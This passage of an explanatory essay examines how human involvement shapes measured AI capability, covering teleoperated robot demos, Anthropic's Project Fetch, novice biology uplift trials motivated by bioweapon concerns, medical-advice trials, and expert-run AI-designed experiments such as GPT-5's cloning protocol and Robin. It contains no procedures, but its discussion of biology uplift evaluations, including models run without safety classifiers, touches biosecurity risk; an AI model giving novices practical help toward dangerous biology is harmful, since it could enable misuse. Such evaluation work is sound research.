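A person can also control a robot's every movement from a distance, as researchers routinely do to collect training data. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, recorded 100 such demonstrations for each of their fixed tasks. But a video made this way can look just like autonomous behaviour. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt, and added in a follow-up post that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. Part of an operator's hand, making the same movements, is visible at the edge of the picture. Such a video shows what the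 robot's hardware can do when a skilled operator controls it, but nothing about the AI. To judge the AI, viewers need to know who or what issued the commands, preferably from a log.

### Project Fetch, with and without people

AI can also help people program a robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured this help in August 2025 with eight Anthropic employees who had no extensive experience with robots. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave one team access to its AI model Claude. Over one day, the teams had to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own control program, and finally without human steering.

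The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude was faster at some tasks, such as writing the control program, though its program was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

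The organizers intervened with both teams. The team without Claude had believed incorrect information online and abandoned the easiest way to connect to the robot. After the team had struggled for a long time, the organizers gave it a hint, which probably made Claude's advantage look smaller than it was. The team with Claude programmed its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off. The organizer was plainly right to stop it, but the task results do not show that the program would have caused a collision.

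Each condition had only one team, so differences between the teams' members could explain much of the result. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have hampered them more than it would other people. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less familiar with AI.

Before the experiment, the organizers checked that Claude Opus 4.1, the model of the time, could not do the tasks alone. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with Opus 4.7 and no human team. It ran three trials and left out the tasks in which a person steers the robot. The table shows the total time for the four tasks that both human teams completed.

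| Who did the programming | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The newer model was almost 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, which shows how quickly an uplift result can become outdated as an estimate of what AI can do alone. The difference does not measure how much the people slowed Claude down, because that older model could not have finished without them.

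A researcher still connected the laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Approving commands would have affected the result only if the researcher refused some or was slow to approve them. Approving the next task may have helped more, because it signaled to the model that the previous task was complete, much like the success reports in Inner Monologue.

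Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but not with enough control. People had fetched the ball with the manufacturer's controller after practice, by watching where it rolled and adjusting each push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot's hardware was capable of the task.

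## Trials in which novices act on AI advice

Project Fetch compared one team that had AI with one team that didn't. An uplift trial makes the same comparison with enough people to average out most of the differences between individuals. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either an AI system or only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then score what the participants achieve without scoring the AI's advice directly.

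Participants in such a trial have more latitude than a technician with a protocol because they receive no finished plan. They decide what to ask, which answers to believe and when to watch a video instead. Their success rate therefore depends on the quality of the advice and on their skill at getting it and acting on it. If novices do badly, the AI may have given poor advice, or it may have been capable of good advice but the novices hardly consulted it.

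Many of these trials are about biology, because governments and AI developers worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the researchers who ran them, and six of the studies were about biology, more than any other subject.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people had up to 156 hours each in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available for the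 last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers.

Three core tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. There was also a warm-up task and a final measuring task. The organizers stated only the goal of each task. They gave safety training but no protocols, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

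The two groups worked in separate rooms, on laptops that blocked messaging and, for the internet group, AI tools. Samples from both groups reached the scorers mixed together, without any sign of who had used AI. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later reported occasional AI use, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, published these success rates:

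| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in that task was significant, at 80% against 63%. But this analysis excludes everyone who dropped out, which can bias the comparison.

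### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). Two more completions would have put the AI group ahead.

The result is even more fragile than these numbers suggest, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success on each task were independent, we could multiply the three success rates and expect about 2% of people with AI and 1% without to complete all three. The actual shares were several times higher, so a few capable people must have accounted for many of the successes. Random assignment can easily put one or two more of these people in one group than in the other.

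Even so, the trial rules out a large average effect. By a standard calculation, AI is unlikely to have lowered the success rate by more than 10 percentage points or raised it by more than 7. Before the results were known, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a gain of 15 points. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the core tasks.

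The trial cannot rule out a smaller benefit, or some harm. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had chosen the trial's size expecting much higher success rates, 40% with AI and 19% without. The average result is also a poor guide to how the few unusually persistent or gifted people would perform, and Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour.

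Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and the chance that AI helps at all is about 86%. The model uses far more than nine successes, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks resemble each other. It also doesn't estimate whether AI helps people complete the whole sequence, since someone who does better at a typical task may still fail to do so.

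The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results overlap, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task is also counted as completing the fourth, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

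Counting completed steps is useful in any trial where few people finish, because every participant then contributes some information. But step counts can mislead when the plan is flawed. In the DNA task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last. We would expect this if some participants were working efficiently through plans that could not succeed, but with 12 successes in one group and 14 in the other, it could also be chance.

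### Where the help was lost

The transcripts show that the models themselves made serious mistakes. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they had to analyse sequences and recommend specific fragments and materials, and they frequently got these wrong. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct ones about equally often. A novice had little chance of spotting the errors and repairing the plan, as an experienced biologist might have done.

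*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a new analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. The analysis confirms that incorrect advice was frequent, so missing hands-on skill cannot have been the only barrier. It also compares a model from mid-2025, which recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, with one from 2026 that gets both right. Incorrect advice is therefore probably a smaller source of failure now, but it is not yet known how many more novices would finish the task with the right advice.

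Poor elicitation is another possible cause. Some participants with AI barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a model things that a beginner lacks the words to describe. Yet participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence that more use does not simply lead to better results, but the evidence is weak because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

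The effect of missing manual skill is harder to judge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to watch an experienced person do the work. But more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. About 80% of all participants also passed the warm-up, which tested careful handling of liquids. A lack of manual skill alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the low success rate in assembling DNA.

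A robot is a useful comparison because it carries out steps consistently but lacks the knowledge to fix a faulty plan. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of biology tasks for AI agents, reports that o4-mini wrote a DNA assembly protocol that ran successfully on a liquid-handling robot. The novices also had access to o4-mini. So a model of that generation could write a sound plan for at least one task of this type, although a single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate and the robot's task differed from the novices'.

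A trial with two groups cannot divide the blame between bad advice, poor elicitation and missing skill. An evaluator could do so by adding two more groups, as in this example with invented success rates:

| What the novices receive | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| AI, used as they like | 15% |
| AI, with a skilled AI user asking the questions | 25% |
| A protocol written by an experienced biologist | 40% |

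Here poor elicitation accounts for 10 percentage points of the shortfall, the difference between the second and third groups. Weaknesses in the AI's advice account for another 15, the difference between the third and fourth. The remaining 60 points are due to missing manual skill, lack of time and bad luck. The skilled AI user has to be someone who doesn't know biology, because otherwise they would correct the advice as they passed it on.

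Such a trial would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 15% success rate from a 25% one. That is hardly feasible for eight weeks of laboratory work, so the evaluator would have to choose one short task or measure progress through the steps of the longer work.

### Comparing people, people with AI, and AI alone

When an AI system can do the whole task itself, evaluators can find where performance is lost with less effort by comparing the scores of people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. If AI alone scores higher than people with AI, the people either failed to get the system to do some of what it could or made its work worse. If people with AI score highest, they added something of their own.

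*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison for biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer coding tasks, each working only with AI or only without it. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but few participants used it.

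The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). These figures are odds ratios, which slightly exaggerate the difference. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and the models were mostly of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

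*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, infers from the two studies that AI may help novices far more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, since handling mistakes such as spills can ruin physical work but don't affect written answers. But the studies also used different tasks, participants and measures of success, so the difference between their results doesn't isolate the effect of physical work.

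Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. With equal time, the experts might have outscored the novices.

On most tests, however, the best models scored higher alone than the novices did with their help.

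| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

Refusals probably do not explain the gap, because about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Misplaced distrust may explain some of it. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Someone who does not know the subject may check a correct answer and wrongly reject it. Participants were also poor judges of their own results. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average.

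Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that conversation between a person and a model is particularly valuable for open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that participants looked up some of the answers. A few found exam questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to end this part of the study early. The exam contributed only 18 questions, so a score of 27.8% amounts to five correct answers. If one or two of those were looked up, discounting them would remove the advantage over the best model.

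*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial in which 573 consultants attempted data science tasks outside their expertise. On three tasks, consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, though not as high as professional data scientists. The consultants clearly added something, because the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that ChatGPT could not solve alone. As in CentaurEval, this choice of tasks largely determined how the AI alone would compare with people using it.

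The three scores are comparable only if people and models receive the same task, which is hard to arrange. In a long virology task in Zhang and colleagues' study, participants received the key scientific paper, but the models had to find the relevant literature themselves. The participants' instructions also accidentally omitted a required section. Having the paper gave participants an advantage over the models and the omission put them at a disadvantage, but the size of each effect is unknown. Comparing the two groups of participants is safer, because both had the paper and the faulty instructions. AI provided no uplift on this task, as people with it scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers think that handing out the paper removed much of the work that AI would have helped with.

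Studies also differ in how they score refusals. Zhang and colleagues scored them as zero when they tested models alone on the long virology task, whereas *ABC-Bench* excludes them. If a model refuses two of ten tasks and solves six of the others, it scores 60% when refusals count as zero and 75% when they are excluded. Counting them as zero shows how the model normally behaves, while excluding them may come closer to showing what a determined user could get from it, provided that the refused tasks are no harder than the rest.

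### Medical advice, from symptoms to decision

A conversation can lose information in both directions, and a large medical trial measured each loss separately. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical situations. For each one, participants had to choose the right kind of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they considered relevant. They used either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old.

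The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for conditions that doctors had listed as relevant.

| Model | Model alone names a relevant condition | A relevant condition comes up in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

With each model, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. On average, then, the identification rate had dropped by about 26 percentage points in the conversations, and it dropped by at least another 34 between the conversations and the participants' answers.

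The first loss arose largely because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only partial information, though in seven of these the person mentioned more later. The models also contributed to the loss. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

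The second loss occurred because people did not pick the right suggestion. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between them.

The comparison group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of people with AI. The models did well when they received the full description, which that comparison alone does not show.

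The gap of roughly 60 points between the models and their users probably overstates the loss, though. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because models and users both had to pick one of five options. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, which is still a loss of at least 12 points. The users did about as well as the comparison group.

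"AI alone" is also a misleading name for the first condition, because doctors had revised the case descriptions until the correct choice of care was unambiguous to a professional. Real patients don't have such a description of their symptoms. The models' high scores therefore show how well they perform on perfectly described cases, and are partly due to the doctors' work.

Bean and colleagues tried replacing the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. How difficult they found a scenario did little to predict how difficult people found it. A newer model might imitate patients better.

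### Whether uplift trials understate capability

A researcher who helped lead the laboratory trial wrote in a post for METR that such trials measure a model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. The trials might therefore understate what the model could do in the real world, where people have longer to learn and other companies build tools around it. The researcher leaves open whether they do.

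Several researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had similar concerns. One, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another said that studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they could use a newly released model after several years of getting better at it. A trial measures the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know the second.

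A beginner at home, like a trial participant, may not think of uploading a photograph, may ignore good advice, and may trust bad advice. If a trial is meant to measure what an ordinary untrained person can do today, its result should include those failures rather than correct for them.

Participants in the laboratory trial had advantages that a novice at home would lack. They had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials, and could do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions, ask anybody for help, or continue after eight weeks. The advantages probably raised the success rates of both groups, but their effect on the uplift is unclear, because AI might have helped a lot or hardly at all with the work participants were spared, such as finding suppliers.

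The reply is convincing for a hospital or employer that wants to know how its current staff would perform with an AI system. It is less convincing for decisions about misuse, because a model can stay in use for years while people learn how to use it, and one determined person may be enough to cause great harm. But if every disappointing trial counts as poor elicitation, no trial could lower anyone's estimate of the risk, so anyone who claims that participants left capability unused should be able to demonstrate that capability.

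By that standard, participants in the computer-based and medical trials left capability unused, because the models scored higher on their own. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Some participants plainly neglected useful functions, but in the DNA task the models often gave wrong answers, and better questions might not have fixed that.

Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by training participants and reporting results separately for skilled and unskilled users of AI. The training needs to cover the trial's own tasks. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training before random assignment, including exercises on image tools, but the examples were general. Showing people how to photograph their own samples and ask the AI about them might have helped more.

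Repeating the trials is at least as important. Four new frontier models appeared during the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, though adding another model for the same participants would cost little. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can apply to every model.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking*, from August 2026, describes a randomized experiment in which ChatGPT improved the work of over 1,000 students on a university assignment. This supports the view that AI can help beginners, but a written assignment involves no physical work. For laboratory tasks, the September review still relies on the 2025 trial, which tested that summer's models. Current models would probably help novices more, if only because they make fewer of the mistakes that held up the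 DNA task.

Future trials will also need a comparison group that stays the same. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which large changes go unnoticed because the point of comparison moves with them. Suppose that novices succeed 7% of the time without AI, and that each year's models add another 7 percentage points. If every trial compares the new models with the previous year's, each will show an uplift of only 7 points, although the success rate will have risen to 35% after four years. Reporting the success rates themselves and keeping one group without AI would make the change visible.

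## When skilled scientists run AI-designed experiments

Skilled scientists mostly raise an AI system's measured capability by supplying technique that the plan leaves out and correcting its errors, whereas novices often lower it by failing to use everything the system could offer them. In many studies, skilled scientists also choose which of the system's ideas to test, and this choice can change the reported success rate more than anything they do at the bench.

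In most of these studies, the scientists want to discover something, so they have good reason to help the AI. Their help becomes a problem when somebody cites the discovery as evidence of what the AI can do by itself.

### GPT-5 and the cloning protocol

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) limited expert help more strictly than most studies. It tested whether GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a routine method in which biologists join pieces of DNA and have bacteria copy the result. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and used a harmless test system.

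The method first joins the DNA and then gets it into the bacteria. For the first stage, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants in each of five rounds, 44 in total. Scientists tested them, counted the bacterial colonies that grew and uploaded the data. Each new prompt included the best results so far. For the second stage, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single batch, with no feedback.

People steered the model very little. The prompts followed a fixed pattern, and OpenAI reports no human input "beyond clarifying questions". Such questions can contain hints, so publishing them would be useful. The laboratory also postponed variants that needed materials it did not have.

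According to OpenAI, nobody picked out the proposals that looked most promising. This probably mattered. The best second-stage variant treated the bacteria in a way that biologists generally avoid because they think the cells are too fragile, so an expert choosing among the 13 might well have dropped it.

The scientists initially measured each variant only once, so the best result was probably partly luck. If none of the 44 variants had any effect, and single measurements varied by chance with a standard deviation of 30% of the baseline, the best of the 44 would still typically look about 66% better than the standard method. OpenAI therefore retested the top eight first-stage variants. Many did worse than before, but one from the fifth round held up. The scientists then tested the winner from each stage in three independent experiments.

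Luck may also have influenced what GPT-5 proposed, since its prompts contained the best single measurements. OpenAI suspects that one family of variants gave results so erratic that a single lucky outlier could keep the family in later rounds.

### What the 79-fold figure compares

Together, the two changes yielded 79 times as many correct clones as the standard protocol from the same amount of starting DNA. The first-stage change alone gave a 2.6-fold improvement, and the second-stage change gave a 36-fold improvement.

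Most of the 79-fold gain in efficiency came from the simpler of the two changes, which altered how the scientists handled the bacteria, and other researchers had already reported a similar idea. The novel mechanism, which uses two added proteins together, belongs to the first stage and accounts for a 2.6-fold gain, although OpenAI introduces the result as a novel mechanism that improved efficiency 79-fold.

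The 79-fold improvement is also weak evidence that GPT-5 learns from experiments, because GPT-5 proposed the more valuable change without seeing any results. Feedback may have added little even in the first stage. The best first-round variant achieved a 2.39-fold improvement, close to the final winner's 2.6-fold, though the two figures come from different experiments.

GPT-5 deserves credit for proposing both changes. In control experiments, the first-stage improvement disappeared when the scientists left out either of the added proteins, so changes in timing and temperature alone cannot explain it. People chose a problem with a fast, clear measure of success, carried out the work, decided what to retest and combined the two successful changes. The headline of Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) also credits the model with the laboratory work, although the article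 explains that human scientists carried out the protocols.

A test with a robot shows how much the scientists' manual skill contributed. Red Queen Bio and Robot on Rails built a robot that could follow a cloning protocol written in plain English. It ran the standard protocol and the best first-round variant, and produced about a tenth as many colonies as skilled people did. But the variant's advantage over the standard protocol was similar, at 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the people.

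Comparing the results with a baseline removed most of the effect of skill. If a scientist's count rises from 1,000 colonies to 2,390, the robot's might rise from 100 to 213, so both more than double. An evaluator who required at least 500 colonies would record a success for the scientist and a failure for the robot, even though both used the same plan. Evaluators should therefore have the same people run the AI's protocol and the standard one.

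This works only for skills that help both protocols equally. A scientist who silently fixes a mistake in the AI's protocol but finds none in the standard one still inflates the ratio. The robot did not necessarily follow the protocols exactly either, because a language model translated the written steps into movements and could have filled in gaps.

### The human work in an automated laboratory

In a larger study, robots ran most of the experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). The model designed mixtures to try to produce a protein without living cells at a lower cost per gram. The laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, in six rounds over six months. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less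 than the best published recipe, which cost $698 per gram.

The paper's list of contributions credits 27 authors with preparing materials, loading the machines or doing experiments by hand, and another six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, nevertheless told Scientific American that the laboratory was the "Waymo" of biology, a reference to the driverless taxis.

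| What people did | How it bears on the result |
|---|---|
| Wrote the robots' protocols and the software that checked designs | GPT-5 chose only the mixtures, within limits that people had set |
| Prepared materials and loaded the machines | Poor work could have lowered the yield of every design |
| Improved the DNA, the cell extract and some solutions between rounds | Could raise later yields whatever GPT-5 proposed |
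| Bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Let GPT-5 pursue its own ideas if a supplier sold what it wanted |
| Gave GPT-5 the paper describing the best published recipe | Let later designs build on other scientists' work |
| Wrote a rubric for ranking GPT-5's designs in the last round | Added expert judgement to the selection |
| Retested the best mixtures by hand | Produced the headline figure |

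Credit is hardest to assign in the fourth round, when performance jumped. GPT-5 had just received internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper with the best published recipe. Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5's designs. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) highlights the model's new tools and reading, and mentions the need for people to improve the protocol only under limitations. In GPT-5's favour, it had suggested several of the published recipe's important ingredients before it saw that recipe.

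The 40% figure has a similar problem. People set up the reactions behind it by hand, in the kind of tube used for the earlier recipe. Smith and colleagues took the earlier recipe's yield from its publication, so the comparison also reflects any differences in materials and technique between the two laboratories. Running both recipes side by side at Ginkgo would have isolated the effect of GPT-5's mixture, much as the cloning study did with its baseline.

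GPT-5 generated twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because a checking program would reject some that the robots could not run. Of the 480 plates that the robots made, only two had fundamental design flaws. That 0.4% rate describes GPT-5 together with the checking program, and GPT-5 alone made more mistakes.

For one of the two flawed plates, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and its design filled every well with only two sugars. The robots made the plate as designed, and it produced no protein. A technician would probably have questioned the design before filling 384 wells, and the mistake might never have appeared in the results.

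### How selection changes the hit rate

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and 10 are sound. An expert picks 10 to test, and 5 of those are sound. The expert has kept half of the sound proposals and discarded 85 of the 90 unsound ones. If the experiments go well, the paper reports a hit rate of 50%, although the agent's own rate is 10%.

Readers can't work backwards from the 50%, because very different agents could have produced it.

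| Sound proposals among the agent's 100 | Sound proposals among the expert's 10 | Reported hit rate | Effect of the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | Raised the rate fivefold |
| 50 | 5 | 50% | None |
| 80 | 5 | 50% | Lowered the rate by 30 points |

The second row is realistic because reviewers' grades of AI research ideas hardly predicted which ones would do well after execution. The third row could occur if an agent knows more than the expert judging it.

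Publishing the number of proposals helps less than one might expect. If readers know that the agent made 100 proposals and that 5 of the 10 tested ones succeeded, the agent's own rate could still be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because nobody tested the other 90. The laboratory also has to test a random sample of the rejected proposals. If it tests 18 of the 90 and one succeeds, the estimate is

(5 + 90 × 1/18) ÷ 100 = 10%

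with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 27%. To make this calculation possible, a paper must publish how many proposals the agent generated, how many the laboratory selected and tested, how many of those succeeded, and the same results for the random sample of rejects. The count should include proposals that software discarded before any person saw them. It also helps to know who made the selection and on what grounds, so that another team can judge whether its own experts would choose as well.

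Few laboratories will want to spend money on ideas their experts have rejected. That is reasonable if they want a new drug, but it leaves them without a measurement of the agent's capability.

### Robin and the AI co-scientist

FutureHouse, a research organisation, built Robin, a system of AI agents that searches the literature, proposes drugs and analyses the results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested testing whether drugs could help retinal cells clear away debris, and proposed 30 existing drugs.

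A language model ranked Robin's 30 suggested drugs, and the researchers tested the top five. They highlight one success, Y-27632. If it was the only one, the hit rate among the tested drugs was 20%, but the rate for all 30 could be from 3% (1/30) to 87% (26/30) because the other 25 were untested. In a second round, the researchers tested ten more of Robin's suggestions, and the best was ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma.

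Even the number of drugs tested is uncertain. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives it as ten for the first round. With one success, that would halve the hit rate to 10%.

Expert judgement also influenced the ranking. Experts had compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and the researchers used their choices to write the ranking model's instructions. On average, about seven of the model's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. The instructions come with Robin, so their effect counts towards its performance. Without the ranking, Robin's proposals might have done worse.

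People did more than carry out Robin's physical experiments, although Rodriques and colleagues write that the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven". By the researchers' own account, Robin wrote outlines instead of complete protocols, so they had to supply the details. They replaced a test material Robin had recommended with one that was easier to get, and they took the doses from the literature, choosing the highest where sources differed.

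The researchers tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. This may explain some of ripasudil's lead, which could weaken the claim that Robin improved its ideas between rounds. Equal concentrations would not necessarily have been fairer, since drugs differ in strength. Ghareeb and colleagues say a firm comparison would need tests at several doses.

Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, but a scientist who analyzed the same data calculated 1.75-fold. Both analyses found that the drug helped, but anyone who quotes the effect size should say whose analysis it comes from. Nature published the work in May 2026, with additional tests in human retinal cells.

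Google's AI co-scientist generates hypotheses and plans experiments. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked it how changes in gene regulation contribute to liver scarring. It suggested three drug targets, and for comparison, one of the researchers chose two others from the literature. The team tested drugs against all five in miniature livers grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells, while drugs against the researcher's two targets did not reduce it.

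The same laboratory tested both sets of targets, so its skill cannot easily explain the difference. But there were only five targets. If two work and chance alone decides who proposed them, both will be among the AI's three 30% of the time (3/5 × 2/4). The researchers had also narrowed the search to gene regulation before the system made any suggestions, which may have ruled out many worse ideas.

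### Whether it matters who held the pipette

Many scientists would reply that a real discovery is valid no matter who carried out the experiment. If the new cloning protocol yields 79 times as many clones, it does so whether the idea came from GPT-5, a professor or an accident. Similarly, people still admire AlphaGo's Move 37 even though a human operator placed the stone.

This settles the scientific claim, which is about DNA and bacteria. If the final result holds up in fresh experiments, the claim stands even if the laboratory selected one good idea after testing it alongside 1,000 bad ones.

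Whether GPT-5 made a discovery autonomously depends on what would have happened without the scientists' contributions, which can't be determined from the discovery alone. If an expert corrected a fatal mistake in GPT-5's protocol before running it, the protocol would work just as well as one GPT-5 had gotten right by itself, but GPT-5 would not have found it without the expert.

The two claims also require different replications. Another laboratory can check the discovery by repeating the final protocol, but checking how reliably the agent makes discoveries requires restarting it from the beginning several times, preferably with different executors. The cloning study tested its winning protocols in three independent experiments. However, it reports only one five-round search, and a second search might have found something better or nothing.

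OpenAI ran the cloning study partly to inform its assessments of biological risk, which depends heavily on the skill of whoever carries out the protocols. The result is evidence that GPT-5 can give trained biologists useful new ideas. It does not show how far a novice would get with the same protocols, and the robot's tenfold shortfall in colonies suggests that a lot can depend on skills that protocols don't describe.
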